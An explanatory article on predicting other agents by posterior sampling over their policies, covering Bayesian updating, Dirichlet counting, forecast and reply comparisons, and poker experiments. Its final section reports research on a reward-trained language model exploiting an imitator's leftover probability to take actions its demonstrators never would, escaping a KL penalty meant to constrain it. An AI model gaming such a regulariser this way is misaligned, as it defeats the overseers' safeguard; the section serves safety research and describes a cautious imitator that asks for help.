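# Predicting other agents by posterior sampling over their policies, from one agent to many

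## What does it mean to sample from a posterior over another agent's policy?

Posterior sampling over policies is a method for predicting another agent whose policy, or way of choosing actions, is unknown. A learner starts with a set of policies the agent might follow, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it watches the agent act. It then draws one policy at random according to the current probabilities and treats it as the true one, either to forecast the agent's next action or to choose a reply. The method combines Bayesian beliefs about opponents, which game theorists have studied since the 1960s, with a random draw that goes back to a rule the Yale biostatistician William R. Thompson proposed for drug trials in 1933.

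The main attraction of starting with a list of plausible behaviours is speed. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) point out that building a model of another agent from scratch may take many observations. A learner that already has a list only has to find out which behaviour fits, and a few observations can be enough if the true behaviour, or something close to it, is on the list. This matters for applications such as an adaptive user interface, which has minutes rather than hours to learn what its user is like.

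### Policies and beliefs about them

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed, such as a poker player, a trading program or the driver in the next lane. Agents interact in rounds, and the history is the record of everything observed so far, including everyone's actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. "Play Left nine times in ten" is a policy that ignores the history, while "copy the other player's last move" uses one round of it. A program that learns also follows a policy, because the same history would always lead it to the same action probabilities. An agent's behaviour can therefore change a great deal over time while its policy stays fixed.

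What reinforcement learning researchers call an agent and a policy, game theorists call a player and a strategy (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*). The policies that a learner considers possible are its candidate policies. Many researchers call them "types", after the economist John Harsanyi's work on games in which players lack information about one another.

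The learner's prior is its probability for each candidate before it has seen any actions. The likelihood of a candidate is the probability with which that policy would have produced the actions actually observed. Combining the two gives the posterior, the learner's probabilities after the observations. For a candidate policy π with prior weight w₀(π), the rule is

$$w_t(\pi) = \frac{w_0(\pi)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi(a_\tau \mid h_\tau)}{\sum_{\pi'} w_0(\pi')\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi'(a_\tau \mid h_\tau)}$$

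where a_τ is the other agent's action in round τ and h_τ is the history just before it. In words: multiply each candidate's prior weight by the probability it gave to each observed action, then divide by the total so that the weights sum to one. This is Bayes' rule with policies as the hypotheses. The learner's own moves are part of the history, and the candidates may react to them, but they contribute no factors of their own to the product.

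Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, illustrate the idea with rock-paper-scissors against a stranger. The stranger might copy the learner's previous move or play the move that would have beaten it. If the learner has just played Rock, the first policy plays Rock and the second plays Paper, so one more round distinguishes them. Both policies are deterministic, meaning that after every history they give one action probability one, so a single wrong prediction permanently reduces a candidate's weight to zero. Candidates that randomise can keep some weight after an unlikely action, so the learner has to accumulate evidence to tell them apart.

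### A worked example

Suppose the other agent chooses between Left and Right in every round, and the learner considers three candidate policies, which play Left with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 regardless of what happened before. The learner has no reason to favour any of them, so it starts with equal weights. It then observes the agent play Left, Left, Right.

| Observed so far | Weight of the 0.9 policy | Weight of the 0.5 policy | Weight of the 0.2 policy | Forecast for Left |
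|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Left | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Left, Left | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Left, Left, Right | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

The last row comes from three products. The 0.9 policy gives the sequence probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, the 0.5 policy gives it 0.125, and the 0.2 policy gives it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. These sum to 0.238, and dividing by that total yields the posterior. (The equal prior weights cancel.)

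Each forecast in the right-hand column is the probability of Left under the predictive distribution, which averages the candidates' probabilities, weighted by the posterior. For example, 0.34 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.5 + 0.13 × 0.2 is about 0.60.

One Right in three actions was enough to displace the leading candidate because each Left multiplies the odds of the 0.9 policy against the 0.5 policy by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, whereas each Right multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. One Right therefore cancels the effect of nearly three Lefts. A policy that assigns high probability to one action loses much more when that action doesn't occur than it gains each time it does.

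When the candidate policies are more distinctive, the learner can identify the true one quickly. Albrecht and colleagues ran a Bayesian learner through 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each, giving it ten candidates that always included the true policy. It often identified the true policy after three to five rounds, and usually in under twenty. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) adapts a more general guarantee from a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. If the other agent keeps one policy throughout, that policy is among the candidates, and every candidate starts with positive probability, then the learner's probabilities for the future of the interaction eventually come arbitrarily close to the true ones.

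### Infinitely many candidates, and counting

The agent could play Left with a probability that isn't among the three candidates, such as 0.63, so the learner may want to allow for every probability between zero and one. The usual tool for this is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of action probabilities. It has one positive number m_j for each action j, and its density at the probabilities p₁, …, p_k is proportional to the product of the terms p_j raised to the power m_j − 1. When the agent takes action i, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by p_i, which raises the exponent of p_i by one. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with m_i replaced by m_i + 1.

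Updating thus only requires counting. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes a procedure in which the learner keeps a counter for each action, starting at some positive constant, and adds one whenever it sees that action. The forecast probability of each action is its counter's share of the total. If both counters start at one, the sequence Left, Left, Right brings them to three and two, so the forecast for Left is 3/5. This matches the 0.60 from the three candidates only by coincidence. If the agent's action probabilities never change, the forecast approaches them as the rounds go on.

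This is close to fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, which George Brown introduced in 1951. In fictitious play, each player uses the frequencies of the other's past actions as a forecast and plays the best response to it. After Left, Left, Right, fictitious play gives Left a probability of 2/3, while the Dirichlet learner gives it 3/5. The Dirichlet learner's starting counters act like imaginary earlier rounds, one of each action, and affect the forecast less as real rounds accumulate. After 200 Lefts in 300 rounds, the two forecasts differ by about a tenth of a percentage point.

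Plain counting can't capture an agent that reacts to events, but the learner can keep separate counts for separate situations. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) does this for a small version of poker, with an independent Dirichlet distribution over fold, call and raise at every decision point the opponent could face. The counts are easy to update only when the learner can see which situation the opponent was in, which it can't when the opponent folds without showing their cards.

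### Using a sampled policy to forecast

For the three candidates above, a draw from the posterior returns the 0.9 policy with probability 0.34, the 0.5 policy with probability 0.53, and the 0.2 policy with probability 0.13. A learner that uses the drawn policy's probability as its forecast will forecast 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2, but never 0.60, although its forecasts average 0.60 over many draws. The next section examines how much this reduces accuracy.

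The learner could instead take a second random step by sampling an action from the drawn policy. The chance that this simulated action is Left is exactly the predictive probability, about 0.60, because the two steps together reproduce the weighted average. The learner can also draw one policy and simulate ten rounds with it, which gives a sample from the learner's beliefs about the next ten rounds. Planning programs use this method. Albrecht and Stone describe one by Samuel Barrett and co-workers that draws a policy for each of the other agents at the start of every simulated run, then searches for its own best action across many such runs.

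### Using a sampled policy to choose a reply

Choosing a reply requires knowing the payoffs, whereas forecasting does not. A best response is a policy that earns the most, on average, against given policies of the others. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the matching player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. The matching player's best response to someone who shows heads more than half the time is to always show heads. If the opponent shows heads exactly half the time, every policy is a best response.

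A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile (one policy for each agent) in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads and tails with equal probability, because an opponent could exploit any bias toward one side.

Now suppose the learner is the matching player, with Left and Right in place of heads and tails. It could respond to the predictive distribution, which gives Left 0.60, and play Left. Or it could use Thompson sampling, drawing one policy from the posterior and responding to that. The best response is Left to the 0.9 policy and Right to the 0.2 policy. Both actions do equally well against the 0.5 policy, so if the learner tosses a coin in that case, it plays Left about 60 per cent of the time overall. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson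 sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, explain the difference by the order of operations: the first learner averages over its uncertainty and then optimises, while the second picks one belief at random and then optimises for it.

If only the next round counts, averaging first is better. Always playing Left earns an expected 0.19 points under the learner's own beliefs, while the random reply earns 0.04. Ganzfried cites a general result that a policy has the same expected payoff against the average of a distribution over opponents as against the distribution itself, provided the average is taken over complete plans of play and not separately at each decision. A learner that maximizes only its next expected payoff therefore loses nothing by replying to the average.

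Replying to a random draw can give the learner extra information in some games but not in others. In matching pennies, the learner sees the opponent's coin whatever it plays, so against these three candidates the random draw loses points without gaining any information. In other settings, the learner's choices determine what it sees. Southey and colleagues warn that a poker program that always replies to the most likely opponent may never explore the rest of that opponent's play. Replying to a random draw gives every candidate with positive weight some chance of guiding the program's play.

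### From drug trials to games

In Thompson's 1933 problem, which has no opponent, a doctor has two treatments with unknown success rates and a stream of patients. The evidence so far gives some probability P that the first treatment is better. The doctor could give each treatment to half the patients until it is clear which is better, but many patients would then get the worse one. Switching everyone to the treatment that currently looks better is also risky, because a good treatment that had bad luck early on would never be tried again. Thompson proposed giving the first treatment to a fraction P of the patients and the second to the remaining 1 − P, adjusting the split as results came in. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of such problems, reproduces a passage in which Thompson defended "the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action".

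Two years later Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, gave a reason for matching the fraction of patients who get a treatment to the probability that it is better. Let P be that probability for the first treatment. If a share f(P) of patients gets the first treatment, the risk of wrongly assigning someone to it is (1 − P) × f(P), and for the second treatment it is P × f(1 − P). Setting f(P) = P makes the two risks equal. This is more a fairness argument than a proof of optimality, and Thompson did not claim the rule was the best possible.

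The 1935 paper also describes a machine for making the draw. Thompson folded the lid of a cardboard box into a triangle and filled it with ball bearings, white for the first treatment and blackened for the second, adding a ball of the matching colour each time a treatment was tried. He then shook the box and read the balls from left to right. The first treatment was chosen if a set number of white balls (one more than that treatment's failures so far) appeared before the corresponding number of black ones. If the only evidence is one failure of the second treatment, the box holds one white ball and two black ones, and the first treatment is chosen unless the white ball comes last, so its chance is 2/3. This equals the posterior probability that the first treatment is better, if all failure rates were equally likely at the start, and the box chooses with that probability without anyone having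 to calculate it. In four simulated trials of 40 patients, with one treatment that always failed and another that failed half the time, the box assigned only 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients to the one that always failed.

Whether this counts as randomisation in the modern sense is debatable. In the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), the statistician Don Berry notes that the 1933 paper referred to fixing a "fraction" of patients and did not quite state that each patient should be assigned at random. The ball bearings of 1935 are clearer evidence of random assignment. Statisticians still build on the rule. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) combines it with rules for when to stop a trial, to balance learning about the treatments against treating the patients.

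In games, the question changes from which treatment is better to which policy the other agent is following. Game theorists had already modelled beliefs of this kind. In Harsanyi's 1967 work, players held probabilities over one another's types, and Kalai and Lehrer followed such beliefs through repeated play in 1993. Southey and colleagues applied posterior sampling to poker under the name "Thompson's response". Their program drew 1,000 opponent policies from its prior, weighted each by its posterior probability given the hands played so far, sampled one according to those weights, and played a best response to it for a whole hand. Ortega and Braun applied the same rule to matching pennies with continuous beliefs. With counters at three for Left and two for Right, the sampled probability of Left exceeds one half with probability 11/16, so their matching player would choose Left about 69 per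 cent of the time.

### Not knowing the policy, and a policy that randomises

The forecast of 0.60 in the three-candidate example combines two sources of uncertainty. The learner does not know which policy the agent has, and each of the three policies chooses actions partly at random. More observations can remove the first source, but the second remains even if the learner knows the policy perfectly.

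The probability of the next action alone doesn't separate uncertainty about the policy from randomness in the agent's choices. If the learner instead knew that the agent plays Left with probability 0.60 in every round, independently, its forecast for the next action would be the same, but its forecast for the next two would differ. The known policy gives two Lefts in a row a probability of 0.36. The three-candidate posterior gives about 0.41, because a first Left would be evidence for the 0.9 policy and would make a second one more likely. For the same reason, a learner that simulates two rounds should use the same sampled policy for both. If it draws a new policy for the second round without updating the posterior, it treats its uncertainty about the policy as randomness in the agent's choices.

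For some agents, a redraw would be right. Albrecht and colleagues consider an agent that switches at random between two types from round to round, always playing A under one and always B under the other. A learner that assumes a single fixed type fails once both actions have appeared, because each candidate has given probability zero to one of them, so all the weights are zero and the posterior is undefined. Adding the probabilities each candidate gave to the observed actions, instead of multiplying them, fixes this case but breaks others. For example, if the agent always plays A and the rival candidate plays A half the time, multiplication drives the rival's weight to zero, as it should, but addition keeps it at one third however many rounds are observed.

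Uncertainty about the policy can also persist without making forecasts less accurate. In another of their examples, the agent cooperates as long as the learner does. If the learner defects, the agent switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. Both types behave identically while the learner cooperates, so the posterior stays equal to the prior and every forecast is correct. The type matters only to a learner that is considering defection. With equal weights on the two types, it should expect permanent retaliation with probability 0.3, and continuing to cooperate will not improve that estimate.

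## Should a forecast use one sampled policy, the average of many, or the likeliest one?

A learner with a posterior over candidate policies can forecast by averaging the policies' action probabilities, weighted by the posterior. It can also draw one policy from the posterior and use that policy's probabilities, or use the policy with the highest posterior weight, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The average forecasts best. A sampled policy does somewhat worse, within known bounds, while the most likely policy can do nearly as well as the average or much worse. When the learner is choosing a reply, how the three methods rank also depends on whether it needs to find out more about its opponent.

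### Three forecasts from one posterior

After seeing Left, Left, Right, the three-candidate learner assigns weights of 0.34, 0.53 and 0.13 to the policies that play Left with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. A common score for a forecast is its log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, measured in nats. The loss is zero for a forecast that was certain and right, 0.69 for an even forecast between two actions, and infinite for a forecast that gave zero probability to the action that occurred. The table gives the learner's expected losses in the next round if its posterior is right.

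| Method | Forecast for Left | Expected log loss | Chance that a guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the candidates | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| One sampled policy | 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Likeliest policy | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The last column shows what a learner does when it must name an action. If it uses the average, it names Left. If it uses a sampled policy, it draws an action from that policy. The most likely policy here plays both actions equally often, so a learner using it picks either with equal probability.

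Sampling one policy does badly on log loss, which is high when a confident forecast is wrong. If the learner draws the 0.9 policy and the agent plays Right, the loss is 2.3 nats. Averaging several draws removes most of the extra loss. Under squared error, the full average has an expected loss of 0.24 and a single draw has 0.30. The difference is the variance of the candidates' probabilities under the posterior, and averaging ten independent draws reduces it to a tenth. A learner that can't compute the full average can therefore come close with a few dozen draws.

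The likeliest policy scores well in this example only because 0.5 happens to be close to 0.60.

### A limit on the average's total loss

The table assumes that the posterior is right about the next round. A stronger result covers the whole run and holds whichever candidate policy the agent is following. It goes back to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of universal prediction. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives a short derivation.

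Write μ for the true policy and π(a₁…aₙ) for the product of the probabilities that a policy π gave to the agent's first n actions, each after the history at the time. Write ξ(a₁…aₙ) for the same product computed from the learner's averaged forecasts. Because the learner updates its weights after every action, this product equals the average of the candidates' products under the prior weights:

$$\xi(a_1\ldots a_n)=\sum_{\pi} w_0(\pi)\,\pi(a_1\ldots a_n)\;\ge\; w_0(\mu)\,\mu(a_1\ldots a_n)$$

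The inequality keeps the true policy's term and drops the others, none of which is negative. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\mu(a_1\ldots a_n)}{\xi(a_1\ldots a_n)}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w_0(\mu)}$$

The left side is the learner's excess log loss, its total loss minus that of a forecaster who knew the true policy. The limit holds for every sequence of actions, so it also holds on average. In any one round, the expected excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probabilities to the forecast, the sum over actions of μ(a) ln(μ(a)/ξ(a)). The expected sum of these divergences over all rounds is at most ln(1/w₀(μ)). However long the agent plays, this limit is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, for three equally weighted candidates, and only about 13.8 nats for a million.

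In the example, the learner's forecasts gave the three observed actions probabilities of 0.53, 0.69 and 0.22, which multiply to 0.079. The 0.5 policy gave the sequence a probability of 0.125. If that policy is the true one, the learner's excess loss so far is ln(0.125/0.079), about 0.45 nats. This is also the logarithm of the factor by which the policy's weight has grown, from 0.33 to 0.53. The two are always equal, so the excess loss is limited because no weight can grow beyond one. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) uses the fact that the learner can treat its current posterior as a new prior. The expected further excess loss is therefore at most ln(1/0.53), or 0.64 nats.

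Hutter concludes that the expected number of rounds in which the forecast misses the true probability by more than ε is at most ln(1/w₀(μ))/ε². For three equally weighted candidates and ε = 0.1, that is about 110 rounds, however long the run. He also bounds the loss from decisions when each loss is between zero and one. If a predictor who knows the true policy loses L in total, a learner who always picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the average loses at most 2D + 2√(LD) more, where D is the total expected divergence. With the same three candidates and L = 100, the extra loss is at most about 23.

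The result about decisions assumes that the learner's choices do not affect what happens next, but many opponents react to those choices. If an opponent retaliates forever after a single defection, an early mistake can cause a larger loss than the formula allows. The limit on log loss still holds, because each forecast already takes the learner's past moves into account, but it covers only the history that actually occurs, not predictions of how the agent would have answered other moves.

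### Guessing with a sampled policy

In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) compared three ways of guessing a yes-or-no answer. The learner could take a weighted vote of the hypotheses that fit the data, draw one of those hypotheses at random, or use the likeliest. They called the random method the Gibbs algorithm and found it nearly as good as the weighted vote, which is optimal.

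Let p be the predictive probability of the most likely action. The best guess is that action, and it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If a learner instead samples a policy and then an action from it, its guess has the same distribution as the agent's real action and is independent of it. With two possible actions, the guess and the real action differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most twice 1 − p. In the example, this is 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.48, against 0.40 for the best guess. With more than two actions, the probability of a mismatch is one minus the sum of the squared predictive probabilities, which is still at most twice 1 − p.

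The ratio comes close to two only when the best guess is almost always right. If p is 0.99, the sampled guess is wrong about 2 per cent of the time and the best guess 1 per cent. With two actions, sampling adds at most 12.5 percentage points to the error rate, reaching that maximum at p = 0.75.

The result assumes that the true policy is, in effect, a random draw from the learner's own beliefs. The lecture note *Gibbs Classifier* (Patterson, 2001) states this condition. A learner with a badly chosen prior may face agents it considers unlikely, and then the factor of two no longer applies. The log-loss limit holds whenever the prior gives the true policy positive weight, although the limit is larger when that weight is small.

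The learner must also draw the action from the sampled policy, rather than take that policy's most likely action. Suppose one candidate policy, with weight 0.99, always plays Left, and the other, with weight 0.01, plays Left 49 per cent of the time and Right otherwise. The best guess is always Left, which is wrong in about 0.5 per cent of rounds. A learner that samples a policy and predicts its most likely action will predict Right in 1 per cent of rounds, nearly always wrongly, and will err about three times as often overall as the best guess.

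Haussler and colleagues also point out a drawback of the vote, since the resulting predictor may not match any of the hypotheses. If the only hypotheses are that an agent always plays Left or always plays Right, the average describes an agent that mixes the two, which matches neither hypothesis. A sampled policy, by contrast, is always one the learner considers possible.

### How often the likeliest policy can be wrong

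Choosing the most likely policy gives the best chance of naming the true one, but that chance may be small. Suppose 100 deterministic candidates have nearly equal weights, and the one with slightly more weight predicts Right while the other 99 predict Left. The most likely policy is then wrong with probability about 0.99, while the vote is wrong with probability about 0.01. A sampled policy's error probability is at most a fixed multiple of the vote's, but the most likely policy's has no such limit.

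The mistakes can add up over a long run. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that error bounds typically grow with the logarithm of 1/w₀(μ) for the average, but with 1/w₀(μ) itself for the likeliest policy. An example in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that introduced their work, shows why.

In one example, there are 1,000 deterministic candidates with almost equal prior weights, and the true policy has slightly less weight than the others. Each of the 999 wrong candidates makes one wrong prediction, each in a different round, and those that fail earlier have slightly more weight. The likeliest candidate in each round is therefore the one about to fail. A learner that uses the likeliest candidate makes 999 mistakes. A learner that takes the weighted vote makes at most one, when only two candidates are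 left. A learner that samples a new policy from the updated posterior in each round expects about 6.5 mistakes, because it rarely draws the candidate about to fail. The average's total log loss is about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so the limit derived above is nearly exact here.

This arrangement is unlikely to arise by chance. When one observation rules out half of the wrong candidates, the true policy soon becomes the most likely one, and all three methods give the same forecast.

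### Forecasting several rounds ahead

A learner that simulates several rounds ahead should keep the same sampled policy throughout each simulated future. For two Lefts in a row, keeping the policy fixed gives the correct probability of 0.41, whereas redrawing the policy each round from an unchanged posterior gives 0.36.

A learner that redraws a policy at each simulated step can correct the error by first updating on the action it just simulated. After a simulated Left, the probability of another rises from 0.60 to 0.69, so the chance of two Lefts is again 0.60 × 0.69 = 0.41. Holding a policy fixed usually takes less computation, because it needs only one draw per simulated future, whereas updating means recomputing the posterior at every step. With a Dirichlet distribution, though, updating only means adding one to a count. If the counts are three for Left and two for Right, the chance of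 two Lefts is 3/5 × 4/6 = 0.40.

The error from redrawing grows with the horizon. The chance of ten Lefts in a row is about 12 per cent if the sampled policy is held fixed, but only 0.6 per cent if a new policy is drawn each round from an unchanged posterior. Using only the likeliest policy gives 0.1 per cent. Both ways of sampling predict an average of about six Lefts in ten rounds, but the standard deviation is 2.8 with the policy held fixed and 1.6 with redraws. A learner that redraws without updating is therefore far too confident about the total, even though its forecast for each round is correct.

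### Three ways to choose a reply

The same three options exist when the learner has to act against the agent. Southey and colleagues compared them in poker. Thompson's response is a reply to a policy drawn from the posterior, the Bayesian best response earns the most on average over the whole posterior, and the maximum a posteriori response is the best response to the most likely policy.

To find the Bayesian best response, the learner works backwards through a tree of everything it might observe in a hand. At each possible ending, it multiplies its payoff by the posterior probability that the opponent's actions lead there. Where the opponent acts or the dealer turns a card, it adds up the values of the branches. Where the learner acts, it keeps the branch with the highest value. When it reaches the start of the hand, it has chosen an action for every situation it could meet.

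The best reply to the whole posterior can be one that isn't best against any single candidate. Suppose the learner gives weights of 0.51 and 0.49 to two kinds of opponent. One bold reply earns 10 points against the first kind and loses 10 against the second, and another does the opposite. A cautious reply earns 3 points against either, so it is the Bayesian best response. Replying to the most likely opponent means playing the first bold reply, which earns 0.2 points on average. Thompson's response chooses randomly between the two bold replies and earns almost nothing on average. Neither of these methods ever plays the cautious reply, because both respond as if the opponent's kind were known, and a bold reply is then always better. Southey and colleagues had such cases in mind when they warned that replying to one peak of a posterior with several peaks may be a mistake.

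### Why the mean policy is enough

A learner that cares only about its expected payoff in the next game can best-respond to the mean of its posterior without losing any of that payoff. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) prove this in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*. They suspected the result was already known but had not seen it written down.

The proof uses the fact that expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities. Let s stand for a complete deterministic plan, which fixes the opponent's action in every situation it might face. A policy that randomises is a probability distribution σ over such plans, and the learner's posterior is a distribution f over the possible σ. If u(r, s) is the payoff of the learner's reply r against plan s, then

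$$\int f(\sigma)\sum_s \sigma(s)\,u(r,s)\,d\sigma \;=\; \sum_s\left(\int f(\sigma)\,\sigma(s)\,d\sigma\right)u(r,s)$$

The left side is the expected payoff against the whole posterior. The bracket on the right is the mean probability of plan s, so the right side is the payoff against the mean policy. The two sides are equal for every reply r, so the same reply is best against both.

The average has to be over complete policies. Suppose an opponent chooses Left or Right and, after Left, chooses again. The learner gives equal weight to a policy that always plays Left and one that always plays Right. Under these beliefs, two Lefts have a probability of 1/2, because an opponent who plays Left once will do so again. Averaging separately at each decision makes the same mistake as redrawing a policy between rounds without updating. It gives Left an even chance both times, so two Lefts get a probability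 of only 1/4. Suppose a bet wins 2 points after two Lefts and loses 1 point otherwise. Under the learner's beliefs, it is worth 0.5 points on average. A learner who used the separate averages would value it at −0.25 points and turn it down.

Complete plans become too numerous in games of any size. In two-player games where no player forgets what they once knew, Ganzfried notes that the learner can average realization plans instead. A realization plan gives, for each sequence of the opponent's own actions, the product of the action probabilities along it. In the example, the mean realization plan gives 1/2 to Left and 1/2 to Left followed by Left. Dividing the second number by the first recovers the right forecast, which is that a second Left is certain after the first. (With several opponents, the average must also preserve the way their policies go together.)

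Averaging at each decision works if the learner's beliefs about different decisions are independent. Separate Dirichlet distributions stay independent as long as the learner sees every situation in which the opponent acted. Hidden cards break this independence, because an action that could have come from several cards links the learner's beliefs about how the opponent plays each of them.

### What a random reply can reveal

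The theorem covers only the next game's payoff, and a learner that plays many games may want to give up some of that payoff to learn more. Suppose a poker player gives weight 0.9 to an honest opponent, who bets only with the better hand, and 0.1 to a bluffer, whose bets are bluffs half the time. Both bet equally often, so the player can't tell them apart from the bets alone. Compared with folding, calling a bet loses the player one point against the honest opponent and gains one point, on average, against the bluffer.

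Under these beliefs, calling loses 0.8 points on average, so the Bayesian best response is to fold. Folding hides the opponent's cards, so the weights don't change and the player folds to every later bet too. Responding to the most likely policy has the same result. Thompson's response calls about one bet in ten at first, which loses an average of 0.08 points per bet. If the opponent is a bluffer, there is an 88 per cent chance that the player calls at least once in the first twenty bets, and the first bluff it sees permanently rules out the honest opponent.

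Southey and colleagues saw this problem in a rival poker program that modelled opponents from raw frequencies. Its model could come to predict that the opponent always held a winning hand. The program then folded so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected the model.

Ganzfried gives a condition under which a learner eventually finds the opponent's full policy. The learner must keep using a set of its own strategies, each in a fraction of games that does not shrink to zero, and the observations from those strategies must together identify the policy. Reaching every situation in which the opponent might act is not enough. A learner that always plays a best response to its current model may not meet the condition. One that uses Thompson's response may not meet it either, because its unusual replies become rarer as the posterior narrows.

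### The replies in poker

Southey and colleagues tested the three responses in 2005, mostly in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game they built for research, with a six-card deck and two rounds of betting. The program kept the same 1,000 sampled policies throughout each match of 200 hands. They ran 1,000 matches for each Leduc comparison and 280 for Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ states. In Texas hold'em they tried only Thompson's response.

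In Leduc hold'em, the three responses won almost the same amount against opponents drawn from the prior, and all did better than the frequency-based method. They also performed similarly to one another against an opponent playing a Nash equilibrium. In Texas hold'em, Thompson's response performed much like the frequency-based method, with a small advantage late in the matches.

These results are weak evidence about which reply is best, because the posterior settled on one of the 1,000 samples in fewer than 20 hands. After that, Thompson's response almost always drew the most likely policy and the Bayesian best response gave it most of the weight, so the three programs played almost identically. Southey and colleagues expected larger samples to reduce this effect. But against the frequency-based rival, which kept changing its play, the Bayesian best response did substantially worse than the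 other two. The researchers suggested that this was because the posterior stayed spread over several policies whose best responses conflicted, but they drew no firm conclusion because all three methods assume an opponent that doesn't change.

Ganzfried and Sun compared the same sampled replies with an exact Bayesian best response, in a game small enough that the exact response can be computed. The opponent receives a King or a Jack with equal probability and bets $10 or $1. The learner always holds a Queen and either calls or folds. It never sees the opponent's card, even after calling. To compute the posterior exactly, the algorithm sums over all the ways the observed bets could divide between Kings and Jacks. The table shows the average winnings per hand, in dollars, against opponents drawn from the prior.

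| Reply | No observations, 1,000 samples | 25 hands, 1,000 samples | 25 hands, 10 samples | 100 hands, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian best response | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Sampled Bayesian best response | 0.000 | −0.007 | −0.163 | −0.313 |
| Likeliest sample | −0.165 | −0.266 | −0.266 | −0.308 |
| Thompson's response | −0.210 | −0.300 | −0.284 | −0.373 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

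With 1,000 samples, the sampled average was almost as good as the exact average. With ten samples, it lost its advantage over the most likely sample within 100 hands. The other two sampled replies were worse from the start, and neither gained much from more samples because each acts on a single policy.

More observations made the sampled replies worse. Ganzfried and Sun attribute this to sampling noise, and the game's symmetry shows how it can happen. The prior is the same for Kings and Jacks, and bet size alone can't show which card the bettor holds. The exact posterior mean therefore stays the same for both cards, and the best reply is always to call, which breaks even on average. An individual sample, however, links bets to cards arbitrarily. As bets accumulate, the weight moves to the samples that best match the overall frequency of big bets, and the learner acts on whatever links those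 samples contain.

The experiment also gave Thompson's response no way to make up for what it lost by replying at random, since calling and folding revealed equally little about the opponent. In Ganzfried's later comparison, which used a three-card game called Kuhn poker, both players see the cards when nobody folds. Over 3,000 hands against each of 100 opponents, with ten samples per match, the three replies again finished close together. By the final hand, the Bayesian best response was earning 0.557 per hand, Thompson's response 0.547 and the response to the most likely sample 0.537, while a player who knew the opponent's policy would have earned 0.576. None of the three could learn a policy that was missing from its ten samples. A program that searched all possible policies for the most likely one earned 0.573, so replying to the most likely policy can work very well with a thorough search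 and plenty of data.

### Acting only where the candidates agree

In some tasks, the learner's forecast is also its action. An imitator, for example, watches a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job, and then takes over and tries to act as the demonstrator would have. Drawing its actions from the average of many policies can be dangerous, even though that average forecasts well.

KL divergence is asymmetric. The log-loss limit keeps the divergence from the true policy to the average small, but it doesn't bound the reverse. If a demonstrator never plays Right and the average gives Right a probability of 0.01, the forecast loses only 0.01 nats per round. But an imitator that acts on the average will play Right about once in a hundred rounds, and the divergence from the average to the true policy is infinite.

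*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a second program exploits this leftover probability. Developers often train language models to earn a reward while penalising them for moving too far from a model that imitates people. In an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian imitator has seen too little to rule out many actions that those people would never take, so it gives them some probability. A program trained to earn reward can choose those actions and incur only a small penalty. The paper proves that the penalty can stay small however safe the demonstrators were, and that more training data raises it only extremely slowly. When the researchers trained a language model this way, the result was bad but not catastrophic.

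Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already designed an imitator that avoids acting on such leftovers. It ranks the candidates by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. Only the demonstrator's own choices update the posterior.

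In the three-candidate example with α = 0.1, all three policies belong to the leading group. The lowest probability any of them gives Left is 0.2 and the lowest for Right is 0.1, so the imitator asks for help 70 per cent of the time. With α = 0.2, the policy that plays Left with probability 0.2 is no longer in the group, and the imitator plays Left with probability 0.5 and Right with probability 0.1, and asks for help 40 per cent of the time. If every leading candidate gives an action probability zero, the imitator never takes it unaided.

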